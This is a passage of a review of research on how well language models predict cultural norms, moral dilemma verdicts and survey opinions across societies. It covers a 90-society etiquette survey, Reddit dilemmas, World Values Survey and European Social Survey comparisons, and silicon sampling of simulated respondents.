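| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% | 55% (5% to 94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% | 46% (2% to 92%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% | 82% (17% to 99%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% | 58% (4% to 99%) |

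The second column compares a model's estimates with the survey's averages over the 150 scenarios in each society, so a model could score well on it without knowing how societies differ. For the third column, the researchers took one scenario at a time and checked whether the model could tell which societies were stricter about it. The models mostly couldn't, with correlations below 0.30 for between 49% and 66% of scenarios, depending on the model. Noise in the survey doesn't explain these low correlations, since perfect estimates would have reached about 0.90. Correcting for that noise and for the models' own inconsistency only raised the average correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

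The models also estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. This compression shouldn't be counted as a separate failure, because a forecaster with only a vague idea of which societies are stricter should keep its estimates close together. Large differences in the wrong places would make its errors worse. Squared error is smallest when the ratio of the estimates' spread to the true spread equals the correlation between the estimated and true values. For GPT-5 that ratio would be roughly 27%, but it was actually 49%. All four models spread the societies out more than their accuracy justified. Telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences would therefore make its forecasts worse, unless it also became better at judging which societies are stricter.

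Eriksson and colleagues can't say whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it and fail to use it. They do rule out a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, because within a society the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios were spread 33% to 58% more widely than people's. The models rated acceptable behaviour as more acceptable than people did and bad manners as worse, as one might expect from a model that has learned conventional verdicts and applies them too confidently.

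The American result, in which models came closer to the survey average than nearly every individual did, did not hold across societies either. GPT-5.4 beat 46% of respondents in the average society and only 2% in its worst. Claude Opus 4.6 beat 82% in the average society, although it had the lowest correlation across societies of the four models, so beating individuals evidently requires very little knowledge of what makes their society different.

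The models could tell the societies apart on a few behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking, and the other models had nearly the same order. Respondents tended to describe the problem with the better-predicted behaviours as vulgarity rather than a lack of consideration or sense. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that people write more about cultural differences of this kind. That seems plausible, since travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public but are unlikely to cover reading newspapers. But the explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours. The pattern would also fit a model that relied on a rough idea of which countries are conservative, which helps with kissing but not with most other behaviours.

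To check whether English prompts had hidden some of what the models had learned, the researchers put 30 of the scenarios to the models in the survey languages of 16 societies. This helped a little. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' underestimation of the differences between societies shrank by 22% to 69%. But the larger differences were not always more accurate. When the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four languages, the extra variation matched the survey better in two models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed an especially clean comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

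The researchers also left out the society's name to find each model's default answers. In three of the four models, these were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the default answers were not especially close to what Americans had actually said. When the researchers ranked the 90 surveyed societies by how closely their answers matched a model's defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

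The models were just as poor at estimating changes over time. An earlier survey had asked people in 26 of the societies about 120 of the scenarios between 2000 and 2003. The researchers asked the models to estimate ratings for twenty years ago and for the present, then compared the estimated changes with the measured ones. GPT-5.4's estimates were unrelated to the measured changes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a weak relation, which disappeared when the researchers removed the scenarios about listening to music on headphones, a habit that has obviously become more common. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed a notable correlation, at 0.35. These comparisons are rough because the two surveys questioned different people.

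The earlier survey was published in 2011 and the 90-society survey in 2025, so newer models may well have seen both. If they did, it barely improved their scores, so exposure to published ratings does not seem to be enough to produce high scores on this kind of test. This makes it somewhat less likely that recall of published ratings explains the American result.

The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. But the students' averages were almost identical to those for all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The samples also agreed fairly well with representative surveys on belief in God and two other values, with correlations across countries of 0.73 to 0.85. A better survey might improve the models' scores somewhat, but it would have to be very different to raise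 correlations of 0.3 to a good level.

The models' estimates were closer for more developed societies, but this may be because those societies are easier to predict, not because the models know them better. More developed societies tend to have more typical norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. When the researchers controlled for these two properties, most or all of the advantage disappeared.

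### Dilemmas that split people

The comparisons so far have been with an average, which doesn't show how much people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tests disagreement using the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person asked about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. Other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason.

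The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each post without the forum's characteristic language. They then used the same model to check three times whether each rewritten post resembled one from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, or 32 per dilemma. About a fifth of the dilemmas fell into each of five bands of agreement, from nearly even splits to near-unanimity.

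The retelling also reduced the models' tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. With the original posts, the models matched the forum well when more than 90% of users sided with the narrator, but much less well when more than 90% sided against the narrator. With the retold versions, they did about equally well in both cases. In a separate check, readers of the retold versions gave the most common answer among readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time, so the retelling seems to have preserved the content.

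For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for as many judgements as people had given, then compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's replies that did. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's replies said "acceptable", the gap was 30 percentage points. The average gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models and 28 for Anthropic's. Mixing the replies of all the models into what the researchers call a council reduced it to 22. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of a given age and gender did not reduce the gap.

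These figures are worse than they look, because in a set of dilemmas balanced like this one, a program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of 25 points, and so would one that tossed a coin. OpenAI's models did no better than either on average, but their errors resembled those of the program that always gave the majority verdict. They matched people closely where at least 90% of people agreed, and had a gap of about 34 points where people split almost evenly. Giving the same verdict every time would leave a gap of at least 40 points there, so the models did vary their answers, but far less than people did. Checking only whether the models agreed with the majority would have hidden most of these errors.

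The researchers then used a program to extract the values cited in each explanation, and sorted the 3,783 expressions into 60 categories, which five people checked and revised. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, including autonomy, care and honesty. But the top ten accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, against 5.5% of people's. Values such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare were relatively rare in the models' explanations.

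Part of this difference may be stylistic. Thousands of people wrote the human explanations, while the model explanations came from only ten models, and models often use the same stock phrases to make different points. A user who writes "family comes first" and a model that writes about respecting boundaries may also differ more in vocabulary than in which details of the case they responded to. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The difference is also consistent with the verdicts, because a model that treats every quarrel as a question of autonomy will tend to favour the same side each time.

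### Sampling value profiles

Russo and colleagues tried to restore the missing disagreement by giving the model a different set of values each time it answered. They call the method Dynamic Moral Profiling. It begins with the share of people's explanations that mention each value v:

G₀(v) = (explanations that mention v) ÷ (all explanations)

People appeal to different values in a dispute about money than in one about a wedding, so each topic t gets its own version of these shares:

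G(t) ~ Dirichlet(α × G₀)

A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that add up to 1 and scatter around a chosen centre, here the overall average G₀. The larger α is, the closer topics tend to stay to that average. The researchers set α to 10.

If a dilemma has 32 human judgements, the method draws 32 value profiles from the distribution for its topic. A profile might give most weight to loyalty, some to honesty and a little to privacy. The model then judges the dilemma once with each profile, and is told to rely entirely on that profile. The profiles contain no information about how people judged that dilemma.

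The average gap was 8 points, down from 22 for the council, which the researchers report as an improvement of 64.3%. In the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%.

An average gap of 8 points is remarkably small. By a rough calculation, two groups of 32 people drawn from the same population would differ by about 8 points on these dilemmas by chance. On the most evenly split dilemmas, they would differ by about 10 points, which makes the reported gap of 5 hard to explain. A method that uses only the topic of a dispute should not match people better than a second group of people would.

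Some of the gain probably comes from fitting the method to the data. The researchers compared five settings of α on their dilemmas, and the one they used was clearly the best. The gap was 13.7 points with α at 5 and 11.6 with α at 20. On 300 further dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. This 54.2% improvement is the safer figure, and it is still large.

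A simpler explanation is that any source of variety would help a model that varies too little. A program that just gave the more popular verdict three times out of four would have an average gap of about 14 points, not much worse than 11. But the researchers also built profiles from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and these did not improve on the existing results at all, although they too changed from one answer to the next. The detailed human values therefore seem to have contributed something besides variety.

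A better distribution over 32 answers is of little use to someone who asks for advice once, so the researchers had the model merge several profiles into one reply. They showed the results to 100 people, who rated the merged replies as reflecting more perspectives than ordinary replies (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

The method works by bringing in facts about people's values from outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the models could already predict accurately how people would split.

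### Newer models

Russo and colleagues tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Llama 3. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had already reported the main results in a preprint that July. The available evidence on somewhat newer models suggests that a single model still tends to settle on one answer, though models from 2026 might vary their verdicts more.

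van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 posts from the same forum, all from early 2025, to four models. To see how much the verdicts varied, they asked about 200 of the posts 15 times each. On a scale where 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all five possible verdicts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.04 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.06. DeepSeek V3 varied more, at 0.16. The researchers had set the models to answer less randomly than Russo and colleagues did, which accounts for some of this consistency. But no crowd of Reddit users is anywhere near so uniform on the harder cases.

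A model that gives the same verdict every time it is asked may still change it when the story is told differently. Retelling a story from another point of view, with the conflict unchanged, altered 24.3% of the verdicts. Trivial edits altered 7.5%, which is about as often as the models contradicted themselves when nothing was edited. The changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases and were more likely where a model's repeated answers had already varied. So the models do respond to ambiguity in some way, even though asking GPT-4.1 the same question 15 times would show little sign of it.

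Different models can supply some of the variety that one model lacks. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged more than 10,000 posts from the forum. Each model was fairly consistent with itself but often disagreed with the others. Together, they came close to the users' consensus, which may be why the council did better than any single model. This variety depends on companies continuing to train models that disagree.

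More recent models may disagree less. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short moral cases, such as whether an excuse for neglecting a duty was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of them. The models agreed with one another 91% of the time, and the people 88%. Most of the cases were clear and each had three human judges, so there was little human disagreement for the models to miss.

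The reasons were less similar than the verdicts. When a case involved wrongdoing, the judges chose which of ten principles it violated, such as honesty or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. In everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.42 between two people. Machidon and colleagues take the 0.35 as evidence that people and models agree on verdicts for different reasons, but a model's reasons were not much further from a person's than another person's were. The overlap among the three leading models was 0.69, so they tended to choose the same principles for a given case more often than people did.

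These results are consistent with models having learned very well what Americans consider normal, but much less precisely where other societies differ. The models' verdicts are also far less divided than people's, though verdicts alone can't show whether the models could have predicted that division.

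## Surveys put to models answering as themselves

A model's default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt mentions no group, are weaker evidence of knowledge than its forecasts. But they can be used to test the simple explanation that models just repeat what most people in some country say. If that were true, a model's default answers should match that country's majority answers on most topics.

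Researchers send the model a survey question with its original answer options and no description of a respondent, then compare the reply with the answers of each country or subgroup. To get a distribution instead of a single answer, early studies used the probability the model assigned to each option as its next word. This works only if the company reveals those probabilities, and they are often badly calibrated. Other researchers therefore ask the same question many times and count the replies, or ask the model to state a percentage for each option. Stated percentages are somewhat ambiguous, since a model that puts 31% on an option when no country is mentioned may be predicting how people in general would answer.

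### Before and after human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues established this approach in 2023 by putting 1,498 Pew questions to nine models. They scored agreement as one minus the Wasserstein distance between answer distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. *AI political opinions differ from most Americans*, a summary of their results, gives OpenAI's davinci a score of 0.791 against the US population. The average demographic group scored 0.949 and the lowest-scoring group 0.865, so davinci was further from the US population than any of the groups were.

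The models that had also gone through post-training with human feedback gave answers more like those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and less like those of the population overall. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that recent models of this kind, such as text-davinci-003, matched the population worst. The nine models were least representative of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

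This score can drop because the model's opinions have changed or because it has started to give the same opinion every time, which lowers its score on any question that divides people. But repetition alone doesn't easily explain why the answers moved towards those of liberal and wealthy people, so feedback training probably changed the opinions too.

Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 60 countries in the same year, using Anthropic's Claude. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* recounts that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. The paper also compares eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions, with each model stating a percentage for each option. GPT-5 did best, with an average score of 0.862 across the countries.

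A score of 0.86 can be only slightly better than guessing evenly. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options of a question, a program that puts 25% on each option scores 0.83. The researchers used a more demanding comparison, the average of all the countries' distributions. This worldwide average matched most countries better than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did. In Chile, for example, the average did better even though DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.895 was among its highest. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other developed countries better than the average did. Its lowest score was 0.786, for Egypt.

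### Fifty thousand Europeans

National distributions can't show which people within a country a model resembles. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* therefore compared ten models with each of the 50,116 people who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers used all 47 questions about values and opinions that were not specific to one country, including questions on trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. They asked each question 20 times in English and took the model's most common reply. For each person and question, they then calculated

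alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ length of the scale

and averaged over the questions. They left out questions that any of the models had refused every time, many of which were controversial.

| Model | Average alignment | Questions with the same reply all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 77% |
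| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 49% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 0.584 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 54% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 0.581 | 32% |

All ten models went through post-training, but they differ greatly in how often they give the same answer when asked the same question again. Post-training evidently doesn't always limit a model to one answer per question.

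The scores are low. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, random replies would score 0.60 on average, always choosing one end would score 0.50, and always choosing the midpoint would score 0.70. Six of the ten models therefore did about as well as random replies would. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tended to answer at the midpoint. Their lead may come more from avoiding large misses than from sharing people's values.

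The questions may also have been a poor fit for models. Twenty-one of them come from Schwartz's scale, in which respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each one. If a model answers that it is not at all like someone who enjoys a good time, its agreement with the majority falls, but the answer reveals little about its values.

The researchers put little weight on the absolute scores. When they allowed for variation in the models' replies and in the set of questions, DeepSeek V4's plausible range was 0.59 to 0.65. The differences between groups of people were much more stable and were similar for most of the models.

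The largest gap was between countries. Averaged over the ten models, alignment was 0.090 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, or nearly one point per question on a scale from 0 to 10. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than the least aligned religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People who were most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to get by. Alignment also rose with education and interest in politics and was higher among non-religious people. Women scored about 0.01 higher than men.

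Some of these gaps could reflect where people live, since Eastern Orthodox Christians mostly live in countries such as Bulgaria and Greece. Conversely, Sweden might score well only because it has more highly educated people and fewer religious ones. To check this second possibility, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 social attributes. The differences between countries hardly shrank; for Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national scores fell from 0.032 to 0.029.

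Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variance in people's alignment with a model, depending on the model, and the 15 social attributes together generally explained no more than that. Country and attributes combined explained between 28% and 43%, so social attributes help to predict who is close to a model even when the country is known. Predictions that let the effect of one attribute depend on another or on the country were only moderately better, so education, income and religion probably matter in much the same way across Europe.

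The choice of questions changed this result. On Schwartz's 21 items alone, country explained much less of the variance for most of the models. The researchers suggest that the other questions partly capture a country's political climate and media. They also suspect that questions about gender equality and gay rights account for much of the gap between religious and non-religious people, since most models either refuse such questions or answer in favour of equal rights.

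### Outside the range of 90 countries

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, examined the topics on which countries differ most. He selected 55 World Values Survey questions with large differences between national averages and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each of them five times, with the instruction to choose the option that best represented its view. Of the 47 questions with more than one valid reply, 40 got the same answer every time. On 31 of the 47, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the national averages for all 90 countries. Some of these were:

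| Question | Claude's answer | Lowest and highest national average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality (1 = never justifiable, 10 = always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| The death penalty (same scale) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Men make better political leaders (1 = agree strongly, 4 = disagree strongly) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1 = objects, 2 = does not) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |
| Incomes (1 = should be more equal, 10 = larger differences needed) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |

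Pourdavood overstates the result by describing these as positions that no human population holds, because a national average can reach the end of a scale only if everybody in the country chooses that end. On the question about drug addicts, which counts as one of the 31, an average of 1.64 means that 64% of people in at least one country gave the same answer as Claude. On homosexuality, 10 is almost certainly the majority answer in the country with an average of 9.02. Anyone with consistently liberal views would fall outside the range on many of these questions.

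The results still count against simple imitation of any national majority. The United States ranked only 14th in similarity to Claude, even though models learn mostly from English text. Its averages correlated with Claude's answers at 0.77, compared with 0.86 for Germany. Germany isn't a close match either, since Claude went beyond the German average on all 31 questions. No country had an average below 4.37 on incomes, so 2 is unlikely to be the most common answer anywhere. A model that repeated the world's most common answers would have landed near the middle of the 90 countries on most questions, instead of at or beyond their edge.

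Claude's answers look more like those of one person who applies a few principles, such as equal treatment and personal freedom, to every question. Pourdavood attributes this to the constitution, the written list of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. An instruction to choose the least discriminatory response sets no limit, so a model that follows it will go to the end of the scale. This is plausible, but he had no version of Claude trained without the constitution for comparison, and he accepts that training text and human ratings may have contributed. The 21 models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* leaned in the same direction, and many of them came from companies other than Anthropic, so the constitution probably isn't needed to explain the direction of Claude's answers, though it may explain how far they go.

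Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. For example, the question on homosexuality became a message from a father whose son had just told him he was gay and whose family disagreed about how to respond. A second copy of Claude placed the advice on the original survey scale, and a human coder who checked 40 of the placements agreed closely with them. Pourdavood then added a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries. Across 545 combinations of question and country, this changed the position implied by the advice only 25% of the time. When the position changed, it moved towards the country's survey average in 60% of cases, only slightly better than chance.

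Other companies' models behave similarly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a duty to one's parents. All three consistently favoured the individual's own wishes, whatever the user's country. A model may be right to give the same advice in every country, since a parent who asks for help with a gay son hasn't asked what most people in that country think.

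These answers are firmer than the midpoint answers in the European study, and much of the difference is probably due to Pourdavood's deliberate choice of divisive questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 questions on a wider range of topics to ten models and found both patterns. The models were fairly neutral on most topics but took progressive positions on a few, such as social tolerance. The European study also found that the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.5 did not answer especially alike, so results for Sonnet 4 may not apply to its successors.

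### Answer order, wording and language

A default answer is informative only if it would stay the same under small changes to the question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reviews earlier research which found that models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. A model with no leaning on a statement might still pick the first option 80% of the time, so researchers would record strong agreement if "agree" came first and strong disagreement if "disagree" did. Averaging the results from both orders would give an even split, which would at least show that the model had no stable answer. The same review mentions that irrelevant text before a question can change the reply, though larger models are fairly consistent when researchers only reword the question. They are less consistent on controversial topics, where surveys of values are most interesting.

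Both the European study and Pourdavood kept the options in the survey's own order. But a preference for the first or last option can't explain Pourdavood's main result, because Claude chose the top of the scale for homosexuality and the bottom for the death penalty. Telling Claude to answer as itself didn't produce the opinions either. When Pourdavood sent the questions alone, refusals rose from 15% to 44% of replies, but on the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98.

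The language of the questions can affect the answers more than the choice of model does. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers were more alike when two models used the same language than when one model used two languages. This is a problem for any claim about "the values" of a model tested only in English.

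Asking a model survey questions in a country's language doesn't always bring its answers closer to those of people there. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asking in Chinese raised GPT-5's score for China from 0.835 to 0.860, but asking in German left its score for Germany at about 0.88. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested models in 11 languages and found that they still favoured values associated with the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

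How researchers collect the answers can even change which model looks most human. Libovický asked his four small models for either a bare number or a justification followed by a number. He also compared two ways of generating replies. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely next word, so it gives the same reply each time. In sampling, it picks among likely words at random, and the researcher averages over many replies. The table shows the average squared difference from the American survey averages, with every scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so lower is closer:

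| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | With reasoning, greedy | With reasoning, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the difference between the United States and Britain was 0.009, and the largest difference between any two countries, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. Mistral is the closest of the four models to Americans in the last column but almost the furthest in the column before it, where its difference from them is much larger than the one between Germany and Iran. Qwen is the closest in the first column and the furthest in the second and third. Sampling gave a closer match in every case, partly because averaging many varied replies pulls a model's score away from the ends of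 the scale, where few national averages lie.

Libovický found that this measure needed about 100 replies per question to stabilize, and that comparisons of whole distributions needed several hundred. Most earlier studies used between one and ten. Larger models may need fewer because many of them give less varied replies, but the European study's 20 replies per question left DeepSeek V4's most common answer uncertain on about half of the questions.

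### Whether the answers hang together

To compare how answers to different questions are linked, Libovický used a measure he calls the self-correlation distance. For every pair of questions i and j, let r(i,j) be the correlation between people's answers across all respondents. Let s(i,j) be the same correlation for the model, with each run through the whole questionnaire counting as one respondent. The measure compares the two tables of correlations:

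self-correlation distance = √( Σ [r(i,j) − s(i,j)]² )

The sum runs over all pairs of questions. A distance of 0 would mean that the answers to every pair were as closely linked in the model as among people, even if the average answers differed. The size of a distance has no meaning on its own, so Libovický used the distances between countries for comparison. Those did not exceed 0.95, while the models' distances from human populations ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1.

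He also measured the overall strength of the links in each table. It was about 1.66 for people and reached 2.80 for Mistral and 3.33 for Qwen, so those models' answers were too strongly linked. Knowing one of their opinions would make the rest easier to guess than a real person's. The excess was especially visible on national pride and cultural identity. When Llama 3 reasoned before answering, the strength of its links was 1.70, almost the same as for people, but its distance was still 1.29, so it must have linked many of the wrong questions.

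Across all the models, languages and countries, set-ups that came closer to a population's average answers tended to have somewhat larger self-correlation distances, meaning that the links between their answers were less realistic. The tendency was modest, with a correlation of −0.39, but a researcher who picked the set-up with the best averages would often have picked one that reproduced those links poorly.

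The method has a drawback when a model answers as itself. People's answers to different questions are correlated because religious and secular people, or rich and poor people, differ on many questions at once. Repeated runs of one model differ only by chance, so there is little reason to expect the same correlations. Each run was also a single long conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers. If a model kept its later answers consistent with an accidental first answer, the correlations would be unusually strong. The large distances are therefore good evidence against treating repeated runs as a sample of the public, but weaker evidence that the models haven't learned which opinions go together. Giving each run a different person to speak for would test that better.

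## Disagreement within simulated populations

Researchers make a silicon sample by having a model answer as a different person in each run. They can then treat the answers as survey responses and check whether the simulated respondents disagree with one another as much as real people do.

### How researchers make a silicon sample

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, describe a typical procedure. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey in Singapore:

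1. They took 14 attributes of one real respondent, including age, sex, religion, ethnicity, education, job and home language.
2. They wrote these into a short description addressed to the model ("You are a 45-year-old man", and so on). The prompt also set the scene, in which it is 2020 and a researcher has come to ask what people value in life.
3. They added survey questions with their answer options and told the model to answer as that person, giving only the number of an option.
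4. They did this 30 times for each respondent, which produced 60,360 simulated respondents.
5. They calculated averages and spreads as they would for any survey, and compared them with those of the real respondents.

Most researchers start a new conversation for each question or small group of questions, so that one answer can't influence the next. Lam and colleagues call this slow sampling. Fast sampling, which puts the whole questionnaire into one prompt, cut the running time from 335 hours to 50 and matched the survey about as well as slow sampling, or slightly better.

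Some researchers vary the method by drawing attributes at random from a group's statistics instead of copying them from real people. Others ask the model for the probability of each option rather than a single answer.

### The original case and the first doubts

Argyle and colleagues proposed the method in 2023. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025), they gave GPT-3 first-person backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, including race, gender, age, ideology and party. Argyle and colleagues thought that direct questions would bring out the biases of the training text, but that the right backstory could bring out the views of a particular group.

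The simulated votes for president matched the real ones 90% of the time, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), a report by the survey company Verasight. The backstories made this agreement easier to reach because they included party identification, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. A simple baseline that predicted votes from party alone would have been right about most partisans but would have had little information about independents. *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of this research, gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 for vote choice but reports that the method had the same weakness and failed for independents.

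In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 simulate respondents to the same survey and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The averages were much like the real ones, but the answers varied far less. They also estimated how attributes such as age and party relate to these feelings, which is what political scientists usually want from such data. According to *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the estimates were wrong. About a third of those had the wrong sign, so a researcher would have concluded, for example, that older people felt warmer towards a group when they felt cooler.

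The same prompt also gave Bisbee and colleagues different results three months later. Newer silicon samples can be more stable, but this doesn't make them more accurate. Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with 21 silicon samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the silicon samples could reproduce their own earlier results very well without matching people equally well.

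### How much spread survives

Lam and colleagues measured the loss of disagreement in a much newer model than Bisbee and colleagues used. They asked it eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether behaviours such as divorce or taking bribes are justifiable. The simulated averages missed the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate error. The simulated answers had only 24% of the real standard deviation with slow sampling and 23% with fast sampling, and an even smaller share of the real variance.

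The table shows some of the results for slow sampling, with standard deviations in brackets. The immigration question is scored from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), and the others from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| Question | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration fills important job vacancies | 1.24 (0.87) | 2.00 (0.01) |
| Claiming benefits fraudulently | 2.51 (2.20) | 1.00 (0.00) |
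| Homosexuality | 3.38 (2.99) | 5.05 (2.08) |
| Divorce | 4.14 (2.86) | 6.02 (1.24) |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 (3.17) | 4.34 (1.18) |
| The death penalty | 4.70 (2.99) | 5.39 (0.64) |

The real figures for the first question imply that about 53% of Singaporeans agreed, 29% disagreed, and the rest were undecided. Nearly all the simulated respondents agreed, which would count as a success under a majority score.

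Every simulated respondent chose "never justifiable" on seven of the ethical questions, including those on theft, bribes, terrorism and a man beating his wife. Most real respondents probably did too, but some did not. Because "never justifiable" is 1, the lowest possible answer, omitting this minority made the simulated averages too low. The error on benefit fraud was 1.5 points. The exception was homosexuality, where the simulated answers had 70% of the real spread, but the simulated respondents were clearly more tolerant than the real ones.

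The model also sometimes missed the majority answer. About 70% of Singaporeans disagreed that immigration gives asylum to political refugees, probably because Singapore takes in hardly any. The simulated respondents mostly agreed, with an average of 1.76 out of 2. That answer would be reasonable in many countries, and it seems to reflect a general pattern in the model's responses more than information about Singapore.

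The loss of spread alone doesn't prove that a model is ignorant. Like countries, profiles (combinations of attributes, such as a married Malay nurse of 40) account for only part of the variance in people's answers. Most of the variance usually lies between people with the same profile. Suppose the 14 attributes explain 6% of the variance. A forecaster who knew Singapore perfectly and gave the exact average for each profile would produce answers with √0.06 ≈ 24% of the real standard deviation, which is the figure Lam and colleagues found. A model can therefore lose three quarters of the spread just by giving its best guess for each profile, even when told to answer as one particular person.

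A silicon sample also gives a fairer test of which opinions go together than repeated runs of a model answering as itself. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of answers was linked, leaving out questions on which the simulated answers didn't vary. With fast sampling, these strengths correlated with the real ones at 0.69 for the ethical questions and 0.42 for immigration. For resampled real respondents, the correlation was almost exactly 1. GPT-5.4 had evidently learned something about which moral opinions go together, but much less about how Singaporeans' views on immigration are connected.

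### Totals that depend on the description

Li and colleagues looked for disagreement inside small subgroups of Americans. They put two questions from the 2020 election study, one on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants, to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The simulated respondents covered the 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occurred in the survey. The researchers worked out the probability that each model assigned to each option, rather than collecting single answers.

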